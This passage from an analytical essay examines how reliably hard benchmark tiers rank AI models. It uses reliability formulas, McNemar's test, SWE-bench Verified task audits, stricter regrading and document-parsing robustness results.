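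The larger problem is that Pearson's r uses raw scores, so large gaps between scores can dominate it, as happened with the three weakest systems on CRM-Agent-Bench. Suppose four models score 4%, 8%, 88% and 92% on the whole tier, and 8%, 4%, 92% and 88% on one fold. The bottom two models have swapped places and so have the top two, so Spearman's ρ is only 0.6, but Pearson's r is still 0.995.

KCSAT-ML's results follow much the same pattern. We calculated a standard deviation of 33 points across the 56 total scores listed for commercial models. Many of these scores are below 20% or above 80%, and often the same model scores low with reasoning off and high with it on. A correlation across these scores mainly reflects whether a fold separates the low group from the high one.

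On almost any eight hard questions, a model that solves 90% of all hard questions will beat one that solves 10%. For closer models, we can calculate how often a random set of questions ranks them correctly. In the table, we assume that the two models get different results on 30% of hard questions.

| True gap on hard questions | Number of questions | Better model ahead | Tied | Better model behind |
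|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 points | 78 | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| 3 points | 8 | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| 3 points | 78 | 65% | 7% | 28% |

The full hard tier orders two models fairly reliably when they are 10 points apart, but when they are 3 points apart, it ranks the worse model higher more than a quarter of the time.

On the 23 hardest questions, which at least 93% of candidates got wrong, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B solves nine and that of Qwen3-VL-32B, a model four times its size, solves six. Both models solve four of the same questions, so five are solved only by the smaller model and two only by the larger. Two equally good models would split those seven questions at least this unevenly 45% of the time.

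Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured the same effect with results from hundreds of models. They picked small sets of questions from large benchmarks and looked for the smallest score gap at which a set would order two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, that gap was almost 15 points for most selection methods. With 100 questions, it was still 4 points for one of the better methods.

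They also looked at 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. For 51% of the pairs of models, a set of 25 questions was unlikely to preserve the order. With 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were still too close for most methods to order. The results barely changed when they compared small sets drawn from whole benchmarks with questions held back from the selection, which is more evidence that overlap isn't the main problem.

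### From half a test to a whole one

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than noise. Psychologists often estimate it by splitting a test in half. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024) randomly divided each person's answers into two batches, scored each batch, and correlated the two scores across people. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and averaged the correlations.

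This split-half correlation is too low as an estimate for the full test, because each half has only half the questions and is therefore noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, corrects for this. If a part of a test has reliability r, a test k times as long, made of similar questions, has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For two halves, k is 2. A split-half correlation of 0.6 gives 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 for the whole test.

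Applying the same formula to KCSAT-ML's correlation of 0.945 between folds, with k = 10, gives a reliability of 0.994 for the full hard tier. Starting from the two-fold figure of 0.997 also gives 0.994. The hard tier is an extremely reliable measure for this roster.

Hard-tier scores would be much less reliable for a group of similar models. A reliability of 0.994 means that noise is 0.6% of the variance. If hard-tier scores are about as spread out as the totals, with a standard deviation of 33 points, the noise has a standard deviation of 33 × √0.006, or about 2.6 points. In a group of models whose hard-tier scores had a standard deviation of only 3.6 points, the same noise would make up half of the variance, and the reliability would be about 0.5. With eight questions instead of 78, it would be 0.09.

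Going from 0.5 to 0.9 would take nine times as many hard questions, 702 instead of 78. New exams are a good source because models can't have trained on their questions before they are published. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) tested models on the 46 mathematics questions of the November 2025 exam right after their release. But KCSAT-ML has only 78 hard questions from twelve years of exams, and at that rate it would take 96 years to collect the other 624.

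### Two tiers with the same true order

Low reliability also makes different tiers look as if they disagree. Spearman described the effect in 1904, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives it in this form:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

This is called attenuation. Let X be an easy tier with many questions and a reliability of 0.9, and Y a hard tier with few questions and a reliability of 0.5. Suppose the two tiers measure exactly the same ability, so that the models' true order is identical on both and the true correlation is 1. The correlation we should expect to observe is

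1 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = √0.45 = 0.67

Here, the correlation between easy and hard tasks is 0.67 rather than 1 entirely because of noise, though a reader could easily take it as evidence that hard tasks require something extra. Even if the easy tier had no noise, noise in the hard tier would limit the correlation to √0.5 = 0.71.

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations when the noise in the two tiers is independent. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that the formula and Spearman–Brown are both approximate for rank correlations.

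Calculating attenuation can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) studied how irrelevant text in a prompt changes models' accuracy on individual questions. Each of eight models had a pattern of changes with a reliability of 0.75 or higher on MMLU-Pro, but the correlations between different models' patterns were close to zero. With reliabilities that high, noise would have reduced the correlations by at most a quarter, so the models really were sensitive to different questions.

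### Correcting the correlation with few models

Dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) reverses the formula and estimates the true correlation. In the example, 0.67/0.67 recovers the true value of 1. With real data, all three numbers are estimates, and small errors in the reliabilities can change the result a lot.

The correction gives an impossible result for the top twelve systems on CRM-Agent-Bench. The correlation between their passes on hard tasks and on the rest was 0.46, compared with about 0.17 expected between a random group of tasks and the rest. Both sides of a random split measure the same mix of abilities, so 0.17 is an estimate of the square root in the formula. The corrected correlation is then 0.46/0.17 = 2.7, but no correlation can exceed 1.

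Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological tests with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, derives a standard error for the corrected correlation that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities, which the usual method treats as known. We applied it to the example with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If all the estimates come from twelve models, the standard error is about 0.32, so the 95% interval around the corrected correlation of 1 starts at 0.37. The two tiers could therefore rank models identically or be only loosely related. The formula is meant for large samples,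 so this interval is rough. With a hundred models, the standard error would be about 0.11.

Testing more models wouldn't remove the attenuation. Rouder and colleagues explain that the number of trials per person determines how far the observed correlation is biased downwards, and the number of people determines how much it varies by chance. In a benchmark, the trials are questions and the people are models, so testing a hundred models on eight hard questions would give a precise estimate of the correlation that is much too low. Correcting for attenuation may not fully remove the bias either. In simulations with ten right-or-wrong questions per test, *A Comparison of Modern and Popular Approaches to Calculating Reliability* found that one correction method gave an average of about 0.65 when the true correlation was 0.7.

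## SWE-bench: hard tasks that no longer separate the leaders

A hard tier with many tasks can still rank models poorly if every model gets the same result on most of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues, and its maintainers publish each submission's result on each task, so it is possible to count the tasks where all models get the same result.

The issues come from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then edits the code. Its edit, called a patch, must pass tests that failed before the project's own fix, plus tests that already passed and should still pass. The agent never sees these tests. To choose the 500 tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 candidates, with three developers reviewing each task. It dropped any task in which any reviewer found a serious flaw, then kept as many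 of the longest tasks as it could and drew the rest at random.

Few tasks in SWE-bench Verified are long. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators estimated 39% of the tasks would take under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and 8% between one and four hours. They put only three tasks above four hours. The labels are also rough. When the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

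### Degenerate tasks

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) audited the published results of 134 submissions without running any models. Each submission combines a model with a scaffold, and the scaffold matters a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solves between 168 and 317 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it runs in.

A task is degenerate for a group of systems if all of them solve it or none does. Such a task adds the same amount to every system's score, so it can't affect their ranking. Tasks that every system solves produce a ceiling effect, and tasks that none solves produce a floor effect.

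| Submissions compared | All solve | None solves | Tasks that can order them | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 | – |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 | – |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 | 0.475 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 | 0.722 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 | 0.940 |
| All 134 | at most 2 | at least 30 | 468 | 0.994 |

Whether the benchmark still separates systems therefore depends on which systems are compared. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers 134 submissions, lists the benchmark as not saturated. That is reasonable for the whole field, but two thirds of the tasks don't help rank the top ten. Across all 134 submissions, those same tasks distinguish strong systems from weak ones better than the other 164 do.

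KR-20, short for Kuder–Richardson formula 20, measures internal consistency, a form of reliability that needs only one run of the test:

KR-20 = (K/(K − 1)) × (1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/V)

K is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the share of systems that solve task i, and V is the variance of the systems' totals. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, V would roughly equal the sum of the single-task variances, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and KR-20 would be near 0. When some systems do well on nearly all tasks and others do badly on nearly all of them, V is far larger than that sum and KR-20 approaches 1.

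Degenerate tasks add nothing to the sum or to V. KR-20 falls to 0.475 because the top ten have nearly equal totals, so over half of the remaining variance would be there even if task results were unrelated. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising KR-20 to 0.9 would take about 5,000 tasks of the same kind, ten times the current number.

The leaders also solve mostly the same tasks. In a typical pair of the sixteen submissions that solve at least 370 tasks, the stronger system solves 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solves. If their successes were unrelated, the figure would be 77.4%. New tasks like the existing ones would therefore mostly be degenerate too.

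All 134 submissions date from 2023 to 2025, and the best solves 396 tasks, or 79.2%. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* leaderboard now ranks Claude Mythos Preview first at 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. The audited top ten solve 449 tasks between them, so Mythos Preview must solve at least about 20 of the 51 that none of them solved. The set of tasks that no leading model solves changes with each generation of models.

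### McNemar's test

Liu and colleagues used an exact McNemar test to check whether one submission really beats the next. Suppose agents A and B attempt 100 tasks. They both solve the same 70 and fail the same 18. A alone solves 9 of the other 12 and B alone solves 3, so A leads 79 to 73.

The test ignores the 88 tasks on which the agents had the same result. For two equally good agents, each of the other 12 is a coin toss. Twelve tosses can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of those have 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. Doubling this, because B could have been the lucky one, gives

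p = 2 × 299/4,096 = 0.146

So two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. A split of 10 to 2 would fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05, with p = 0.039.

The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 tasks, 378 of them shared, so each solves 18 that the other fails (p = 1). Among the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty, the median pair disagrees on 61 tasks and has totals one task apart. For a pair with 61 disagreements to be separable, one agent would need to win at least 39 of them, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. None of the 29 pairs is separable (the smallest p is 0.545), and neither is any pair of agents up to five places apart.

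The top thirty aren't all equally good, though. Of their 435 pairs, 194 are separable, and 41 remain so after a correction for multiple testing. The same test works well when the systems are further apart and there are more tasks. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and 24 submissions scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separates 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

Liu and colleagues removed the degenerate tasks and rescored the top thirty submissions on the 209 tasks that can order the top twenty. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but McNemar's test still could not separate any neighbouring pair, because the removed tasks had never affected its result. Three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but none of them could have been within the top twenty, because each of those submissions lost exactly 250 solved tasks.

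### What a floor does to a hard tier

Floor effects are most likely in a hard tier, and when they occur, the few tasks that any agent can solve decide the whole ranking. In a hypothetical example, five agents, A to E in order of aggregate rank, attempt ten hard tasks. No agent solves any of the first eight, B and C both solve the ninth, and only C solves the tenth. C ranks first, B second, and A, D and E share rank 4, so ρ with the aggregate is 0.22. If A had solved the tenth task instead of C, then A, B and C would tie for first place and ρ would be 0.87, so the result on one task can determine whether the hard tier appears to have its own order or to mostly agree with the leaderboard.

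McNemar's test cannot separate two agents at the 5% level if their hard-tier totals differ by fewer than six tasks, however large the tier. The test counts only the tasks that one agent solves and the other doesn't. Even if all of these favour the same agent, five give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031.

The human time labels in SWE-bench Verified show roughly how much of the hard tier none of the top ten solve. Liu and colleagues report percentages for the tasks that none of the ten solve and those that all ten solve. The remaining figures are estimates based on OpenAI's totals of 196 tasks under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour.

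| Result among the top ten | Tasks | Rated under 15 minutes | Rated over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solve | 285 | 49% | at most 17 tasks |
| Some solve | 164 | about 30% | 11 to 28 tasks |
| None solves | 51 | 14% | 33% (17 tasks) |

The top ten all fail the same 17 of the 45 hard tasks, so at most 28 of those tasks, and possibly as few as 11, can help rank them. Most of the tasks that separate the leaders are of medium length. Vals AI, which ran 88 models in one simple scaffold, also found the clearest differences on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour.

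Some of the tasks that separate close competitors probably do so by luck. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, examined one agent's repeated attempts at 45,769 other coding tasks. The agent solved 49.8% of them every time, 17.7% some of the time, and 32.5% never. Tasks with mixed results can separate two runs of the same agent just as they separate two different agents.

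### Hard tasks and broken tasks

A task that nobody solves may be hard, or its tests may reject correct answers. Liu and colleagues think defects aren't the main reason for degenerate tasks. Before any of these agents existed, annotators estimated how long each task would take, and their estimates rise from the tasks that all ten agents solve to the tasks that none solves.

This is decent evidence that length matters, but it doesn't rule out that many of the tasks are defective. A longer fix involves more choices, and a badly written test could reject valid ones, so hard tasks may also be broken more often. Annotators also expected an engineer to finish seven of the 51 unsolved tasks within 15 minutes each.

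Two reviews suggest that a third or more of the tasks that look hardest may be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Brand and Denain had earlier inspected 40 tasks that none of the top five submissions solved, and they judged 14 to be invalid. Their sample is closer to the tasks that no model solves, but OpenAI used more reviewers.

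A broken task can distort the ranking if a model passes it because it has seen the answer, but not if every model fails it. OpenAI, which no longer reports scores on the benchmark, says that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the Django version that had introduced it. On a small hard tier, a few such successes could put a model first because it had memorized public code. Liu and colleagues found no detectable link between the age of a task and the top ten's success on it, but age is only a rough proxy for exposure during training.

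### Stricter tests for the same patches

Yu and colleagues looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches. Their method, SWE-ABS, adds tests to the existing tasks in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model writes extra tests from the issue, the project's own fix and the original tests. It then loosens any test that requires details specific to that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

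In the second stage, the model writes patches that are deliberately wrong but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and behaves differently from the correct fix. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If a patch is equivalent to the correct fix but fails a test, the model loosens that test.

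To resolve one Django issue, a patch must pass the database password through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The original test used only a text password. The new test uses a numeric password, and 25 patches that had passed now fail because they don't convert it to text.

Yu and colleagues used new tests to regrade 11,041 passing patches from the top thirty agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%) and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. Success rates fell by 14.56 points on average. The leader, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and into fifth place. An earlier method of adding tests had affected ten tasks and lowered scores by 0.70 points.

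Spearman's ρ between the old and new rankings is 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the earlier method. An appendix gives 0.79, but 0.82 appears in the main results and matches the value calculated from the published scores when tied agents share the average rank. An older TRAE submission fell eleven places, from 7th to 18th, and Bloop rose eleven, from 25th to 14th.

The ρ of 0.82 depends heavily on how close these agents' scores are. Their original scores span 8.4 points, and regrading lowered them by 10.6 to 18.4 points, so the losses vary nearly as much as the scores. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that used only a basic command-line scaffold and originally scored from 8.0% to 74.4%. For these models, ρ calculated from the published ranks is 0.99, although the stronger ones again lost around 16 points each.

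Chance also accounts for some of the reshuffling. If every passing patch had the same 19.78% chance of rejection, the agents' losses would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The actual standard deviation is 2.0 points, so chance could explain more than half of the variance. The rest may reflect real differences in how reliable the agents' passing patches are.

### Did the tasks become harder?

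The agents made no new attempts and had never seen the old tests, so the tasks were no harder for them. Regrading could lower a score but not raise it, because SWE-ABS applied the new tests only to patches that had passed the old ones. To the extent that the rejected patches were wrong, the new ranking corrects the old one and doesn't show how agents perform on harder tasks.

Most of the rejections look like corrections. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 35 to incomplete fixes and 47 to faulty logic, for example a patch that requires two permissions where the issue called for replacing one with the other. But they also found that tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the original fix. One required output of at most 42 characters, a limit the project's developers had happened to choose. They repaired these tests before calculating the final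 results. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives a ρ of 0.86.

Some requirements fall between these clear cases because the issue never states them but a careful engineer might infer them. The numeric password is arguably one. Enforcing such a requirement does raise the standard, and an agent that handles it well may have an advantage on real work, but that ability is different from being able to solve a four-hour task.

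The results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark where the best agent scored 45.89%, also suggest that a difficult benchmark doesn't necessarily have strict tests. The new tests lowered scores there by 16.46 points on average, about as much as on SWE-bench Verified. The ρ of 0.82 compares lenient and strict grading of the same patches, not easy and hard tasks. It is indirectly relevant to hard tiers because, where a few passes decide the order, one incorrect patch that passes can change the leader.

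### The winner's curse

Even with perfect tests, the top scorer on a small hard tier is probably overrated, an effect known as the winner's curse. A model's score depends partly on its ability and partly on luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. The top scorer is more likely than the others to have had good luck, so its score tends to be higher than it would be on a fresh set of tasks.

If two models are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score is expected to overstate its true success rate by σ/√π, where σ is the standard error of each score. At a 50% success rate on 500 tasks, σ is 2.24 points and the overstatement is 1.26 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a nearly identical case, with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. The winner scored 51.51% on average, but its true success rate averaged 50.28%. The worse model won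 43.4% of the time.

To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, the researchers drew thousands of random samples of each benchmark's tasks and re-ranked the models on each one. They measured how much higher the top model scored on each sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average difference because scores on a smaller sample are noisier.

On SWE-bench Verified, this lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than the improvement in seven of the thirteen new records that agents set in 2025. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the leaders' scores fell by 3.07 and 3.86 points.

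Xu and colleagues also give a planning rule, based on the SWE-bench Verified results, that the expected overstatement with N tasks is about 25.1/√N points. At 500 tasks this is 1.12 points, ignoring the tie for first place. For the 45 tasks rated over an hour, it is 3.7 points, or between one and two tasks, and halving that would take 180 hard tasks. The 3.7-point figure is rough because the rule assumes the same mix of tasks and models, and a hard tier has a different mix by design. The rule also doesn't apply when one model is clearly ahead. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, the better one won almost every time and the overstatement was less than 0.01 points.

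The same selection effect applies when someone picks out the model that climbs furthest on the hard tier. That model probably had good luck on the hard tasks, bad luck on the others, or both, so it looks more specialized in hard tasks than it is. A fairer method is to pick the model using half of the hard tasks and score it on the other half. When Xu and colleagues did this with 14 whole benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. Splitting 45 hard tasks would leave only 22 or 23 in each half.

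## Document parsing: the same pages under worse conditions

Hard tasks usually differ from easy ones in content as well as difficulty, so either can change a model's rank. Document parsing, the conversion of page images into structured text, lets researchers separate the two. They can print a page, crumple it and photograph it without changing the correct transcription.

A parser has to transcribe the text, rebuild the tables, write out the formulas in code and put everything in reading order. The usual benchmark is OmniDocBench, whose version 1.5 has 1,355 pages of nine types, among them academic papers, newspapers, slides and handwritten notes. Its overall score is the mean of three parts:

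overall = (100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score) / 3

Text edit distance is roughly the share of characters that must change to turn the output into the reference text. The other two parts run from 0 to 100. Models can earn partial credit on a page, so few pages are degenerate the way unsolved coding tasks are.

### Different pages, or the same pages twice

Afolabi and Lee's RankShift study ran sixteen systems on OmniDocBench: twelve specialised models, three general ones such as GPT-5.5, and one pipeline of separate tools. It ranked the systems by text edit distance alone and then compared the rankings in two ways.

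One design divides the pages into non-overlapping groups. Kendall's τ between model rankings averages 0.475 across document types and 0.490 across page layouts. Between academic papers and research reports it is only 0.067, so those two rankings are almost unrelated. The overall leader, dots.ocr, ranks tenth on academic papers. Dolphin 1.5 ranks eleventh overall but fourth on three-column pages.

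These groups are document types, not difficulty tiers, and nobody judged or measured academic papers to be harder than newspapers. A low rank on papers may mean that dots.ocr handles something typical of papers badly, not that it does badly on difficult pages in general. Some groups are also small. Dolphin's fourth place comes from 52 pages, and the nine document types average about 150 pages each. The study doesn't compare random groups of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from document type.

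The other design, described earlier, compares digital files with scans of the same 1,355 pages. The scans come from *Real5-OmniDocBench*, for which Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed every page and captured it under five conditions. Between the two versions, τ is 0.80, and dots.ocr falls from first on the digital files to sixth on the scans.

Comparing digital pages with scans of the same pages is the stronger test of robustness to a hard condition. Each scan has the same text, layout and reference answer as its digital original, and both rankings use the same pages, so neither content nor an unlucky choice of pages can explain the fall. That leaves only the scanning and any randomness in the systems' output. But the test also covers less, because scanning makes a page harder to read without making its tables more complicated.

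Part of the higher τ comes from using the same pages in both rankings, because a system that happens to suit those pages benefits in both. It therefore doesn't mean that scanning matters less than document type.

One system, dots.ocr, causes much of the remaining disagreement. It is in 5 of the 12 pairs of systems that change order, and τ among the other fifteen systems is 0.87. Its first place may not have been very secure to begin with. In *MinerU2.5-Pro*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested nine of the same systems on the same digital pages, and dots.ocr had only the fourth-lowest text edit distance.

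### Resampling pages and resampling models

Afolabi and Lee give a 95% interval of 0.589 to 0.947 for the τ of 0.80. Their interval for the pairwise reversal rate is 6.7% to 13.3%, which is equivalent to a τ between 0.73 and 0.87. Both intervals describe the same comparison, but the first is almost three times as wide.

Both come from a bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with some items appearing twice and others not at all, and recalculates the result. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the reversal rate, the items are pages. For τ, they are models, according to the caption of the results table. (The methods section describes page resampling for both, but the width of the τ interval fits the caption.)

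Resampling the pages while keeping the same sixteen systems shows how much the result might change with other pages of the same kind. Each digital page stays paired with its scan in every draw. The resulting interval is the relevant one for someone choosing among these systems.

Resampling the models while keeping the pages fixed shows how much the result depends on which models were included. Each draw has a (15/16)¹⁶, or 36%, chance of leaving out dots.ocr, and τ tends to be higher when it does. Other draws include dots.ocr two or three times, which counts its reversals repeatedly. The wider interval is the right one for a general claim that scanning hardly changes the order of document parsers. However, calculating it still requires assuming that the sixteen systems are a random sample of all parsers, although the researchers chose them.

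### Regrading the same output

The study also shows how much the ranking changes when only the grading changes. OmniDocBench stores its reference answers in two formats, as annotated blocks and as a continuous Markdown document. The usual grading methods cut a system's output into segments and match each one to a segment of the reference. The two formats divide the page differently, and the Markdown version leaves out or rewrites some blocks. If the grader matches a correct segment to the wrong block, that segment can score close to zero.

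| What changes | Pages | Mean τ |
|---|---|---|
| Document type | Different | 0.475 |
| Page layout | Different | 0.490 |
| Digital file or scan | Same | 0.80 |
| Reference format, matching by segment | Same | about 0.33 |
| Reference format, whole page as one string | Same | 0.77 |
| Formula for text similarity | Same | about 0.78 |

With matching by segment, switching the reference format reverses the order of nearly a third of all model pairs. In one comparison, GLM-OCR drops from 2nd to 13th and RolmOCR climbs from 14th to 5th, although neither model's output changes. Grading the same output against a different reference format therefore changes the ranking far more than scanning the pages does.

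The scan comparison is still valid because both versions are graded the same way. But a poor image could also change where a system puts its line breaks, and the grader might then match the segments differently. This difference in matching could cause part of a fall in rank under worse conditions.

### Bent, badly lit and tilted pages

Scanning is the mildest of the five conditions in Real5-OmniDocBench. For the others, Cui and colleagues used phones to photograph creased and curled paper, pages in shadow or glare, pages on screens, and pages at an angle. Their published scores for twenty systems give the following averages and correlations.

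| Condition | Mean overall score | ρ with the order on scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 87.9 | – |
| Uneven lighting | 85.2 | 0.88 |
| Photographed screen | 83.4 | 0.79 |
| Warped paper | 81.3 | 0.76 |
| Tilted camera | 76.1 | 0.59 |

The harder the condition, the more the order changes.

Noise can't explain the larger changes in rank, because even if page scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of a mean over 1,355 pages would be about half a point. MinerU2.5-Pro, a specialised parser, leads Gemini 3 Pro by 2.6 points on scans but trails it by 8.2 on tilted pages. Gemini scores almost the same in both conditions (89.47 and 89.45), while MinerU2.5-Pro drops from 92.11 to 81.26, and from joint fourth to eleventh. That drop is larger than its score on scans would predict, so its effective robustness to tilt is low.

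*DocPTBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark of photographed documents, also found that specialised parsers' scores fell most. It attributes this to a layout step that divides the page into upright rectangles, which fit slanted or curved text badly. But PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, also a specialised parser, loses only 2 points between scans and tilted pages and leads in all five conditions.

PaddleOCR-VL comes from Baidu, where most of the benchmark's creators work. A test by another team supports its robustness more than its lead. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 newly generated pages that exist as clean images, digitally degraded images and real recaptures, mostly photographs. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 ranks 44th of 58 systems on the clean pages and 39th on the recaptured ones. Its score drops 10.2 points from clean to recaptured pages, which is less than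 the average drop of 14.2 for parsers that work in several stages but more than the average of 9.3 for general models.

Across all 58 systems, ρ between the clean and recaptured pages is 0.91, but among the top ten on clean pages it is 0.53. Range restriction explains some of that drop, but individual ranks also change substantially. TeleOCR loses 18.1 points and falls from first to eighth, while Gemini 3.6 Flash loses 4.2 and rises from sixth to first.

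Human reviewers found 83 of the recaptured pages very difficult to read. Removing them raised scores by 2.3 points on average, but none of the 51 systems in that check moved more than two places.

One PureDocBench result is a reason to be cautious about any single model's change in rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 1.9 points higher on recaptured pages than on clean ones and rises from 32nd to 5th. A worse image shouldn't help, so something else must have affected at least one of the scores. Perhaps it was variation between runs, which testing on the same pages doesn't remove.

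Rankings can also depend on which photographs of the pages are used. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) describes Wild-OmniDocBench, another recapture of OmniDocBench on bent paper and on screens. According to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's parser scores 95.24 on Real5-OmniDocBench, ahead of every rival listed, but 87.94 on Wild-OmniDocBench, behind TeleOCR's 88.53. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) also ranks its own system first on Real5-OmniDocBench. Both companies can report first place because each chose which rivals to include.

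### The hard pages of OmniDocBench v1.6

Wang and colleagues took the more usual approach of adding harder pages. Their April 2026 update, OmniDocBench v1.6, reports three scores: Base for the original 1,355 pages, Hard for 296 new ones, and Full for all 1,651. They also changed the grader to try different ways of splitting and merging a system's output, because the old grader could give a correct formula almost no credit if the system had divided it differently. Afolabi and Lee already used this matching method, and τ between the two reference formats was still only 0.40.

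To find hard pages, Wang and colleagues ran three parsers on a large pool of documents and looked for pages where all three outputs clearly differed. From these they chose pages with nested tables, dense formulas or unusual layouts, and professional annotators wrote the reference answers. They then scored 26 systems, including their own, MinerU2.5-Pro. The table shows eight.

| System | Base | Rank | Hard | Rank |
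|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR | 96.19 | 1 | 92.01 | 3.5 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 96.12 | 2 | 94.08 | 1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 95.72 | 3 | 92.01 | 3.5 |
| Youtu-Parsing | 94.87 | 4 | 89.81 | 11 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 94.49 | 6 | 92.48 | 2 |
| OpenDoc-0.1B | 93.04 | 10 | 82.69 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.96 | 11 | 91.99 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanOCR | 92.45 | 13 | 82.69 | 23.5 |

The rank correlation (ρ) between Base and Hard is 0.79 across all 26 systems and 0.60 among the top ten on Base. Base and Hard have no pages in common, so part-whole overlap doesn't inflate these figures. OpenDoc and HunyuanOCR account for nearly half of the sum of squared rank differences, and without them ρ rises to 0.90.

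The hard pages mainly test difficult tables. All 26 systems have lower table scores on Hard than on Base, but 15 of them have higher formula scores. OpenDoc's table score drops from 88.9 to 67.3, which causes most of its fall. A buyer with simple tables and difficult formulas would learn little from OpenDoc's rank on Hard.

The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the hard pages separate strong systems better. Scores are more spread out on Hard, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points compared with 3.7 on Base, or 1.3 times as much. But Hard is a smaller sample. Judging by how the Base and Hard scores combine into the Full score, Hard contributes about a third of the formula average and 18% of the text average. If individual pages vary equally in both sets, noise would be 1.4 times as large on Hard as on Base for formulas and 2.1 times for text, so it would grow more than the gaps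 between systems. The systems in second to sixth place are within 0.5 points of each other on Hard and 1.6 on Base.

Only MinerU2.5-Pro stands out on Hard, where it leads by 1.6 points, but the team that developed it also chose the test pages. The team kept those 296 pages out of its training data but trained the system on 192,000 other samples that it had labelled hard in the same way. This training doesn't seem to explain the lead, because the system already scored 93.10 on Hard beforehand, more than any competing system, and the training then improved its score more on Base (1.06 points) than on Hard (0.74). The choice of pages or the style of the reference answers could still favour the team's own system. On PureDocBench's clean pages, which another team made, MinerU2.5-Pro ranks only 14th of 58, although it beats GLM-OCR by 7 points.

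Difficult content and difficult conditions also produce different rankings. MinerU2.5-Pro is first on the hard pages and eleventh on tilted ones. Among the twelve systems with published scores for Base, Hard and the tilted pages, ρ is 0.92 between Base and Hard, 0.32 between Base and tilted pages, and 0.40 between Hard and tilted pages. With so few systems, the last two figures are too close to tell apart, so someone who needs to parse photographs taken at an angle would gain little by using the Hard ranking instead of the Base one.

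## Hard tiers built from what models get wrong

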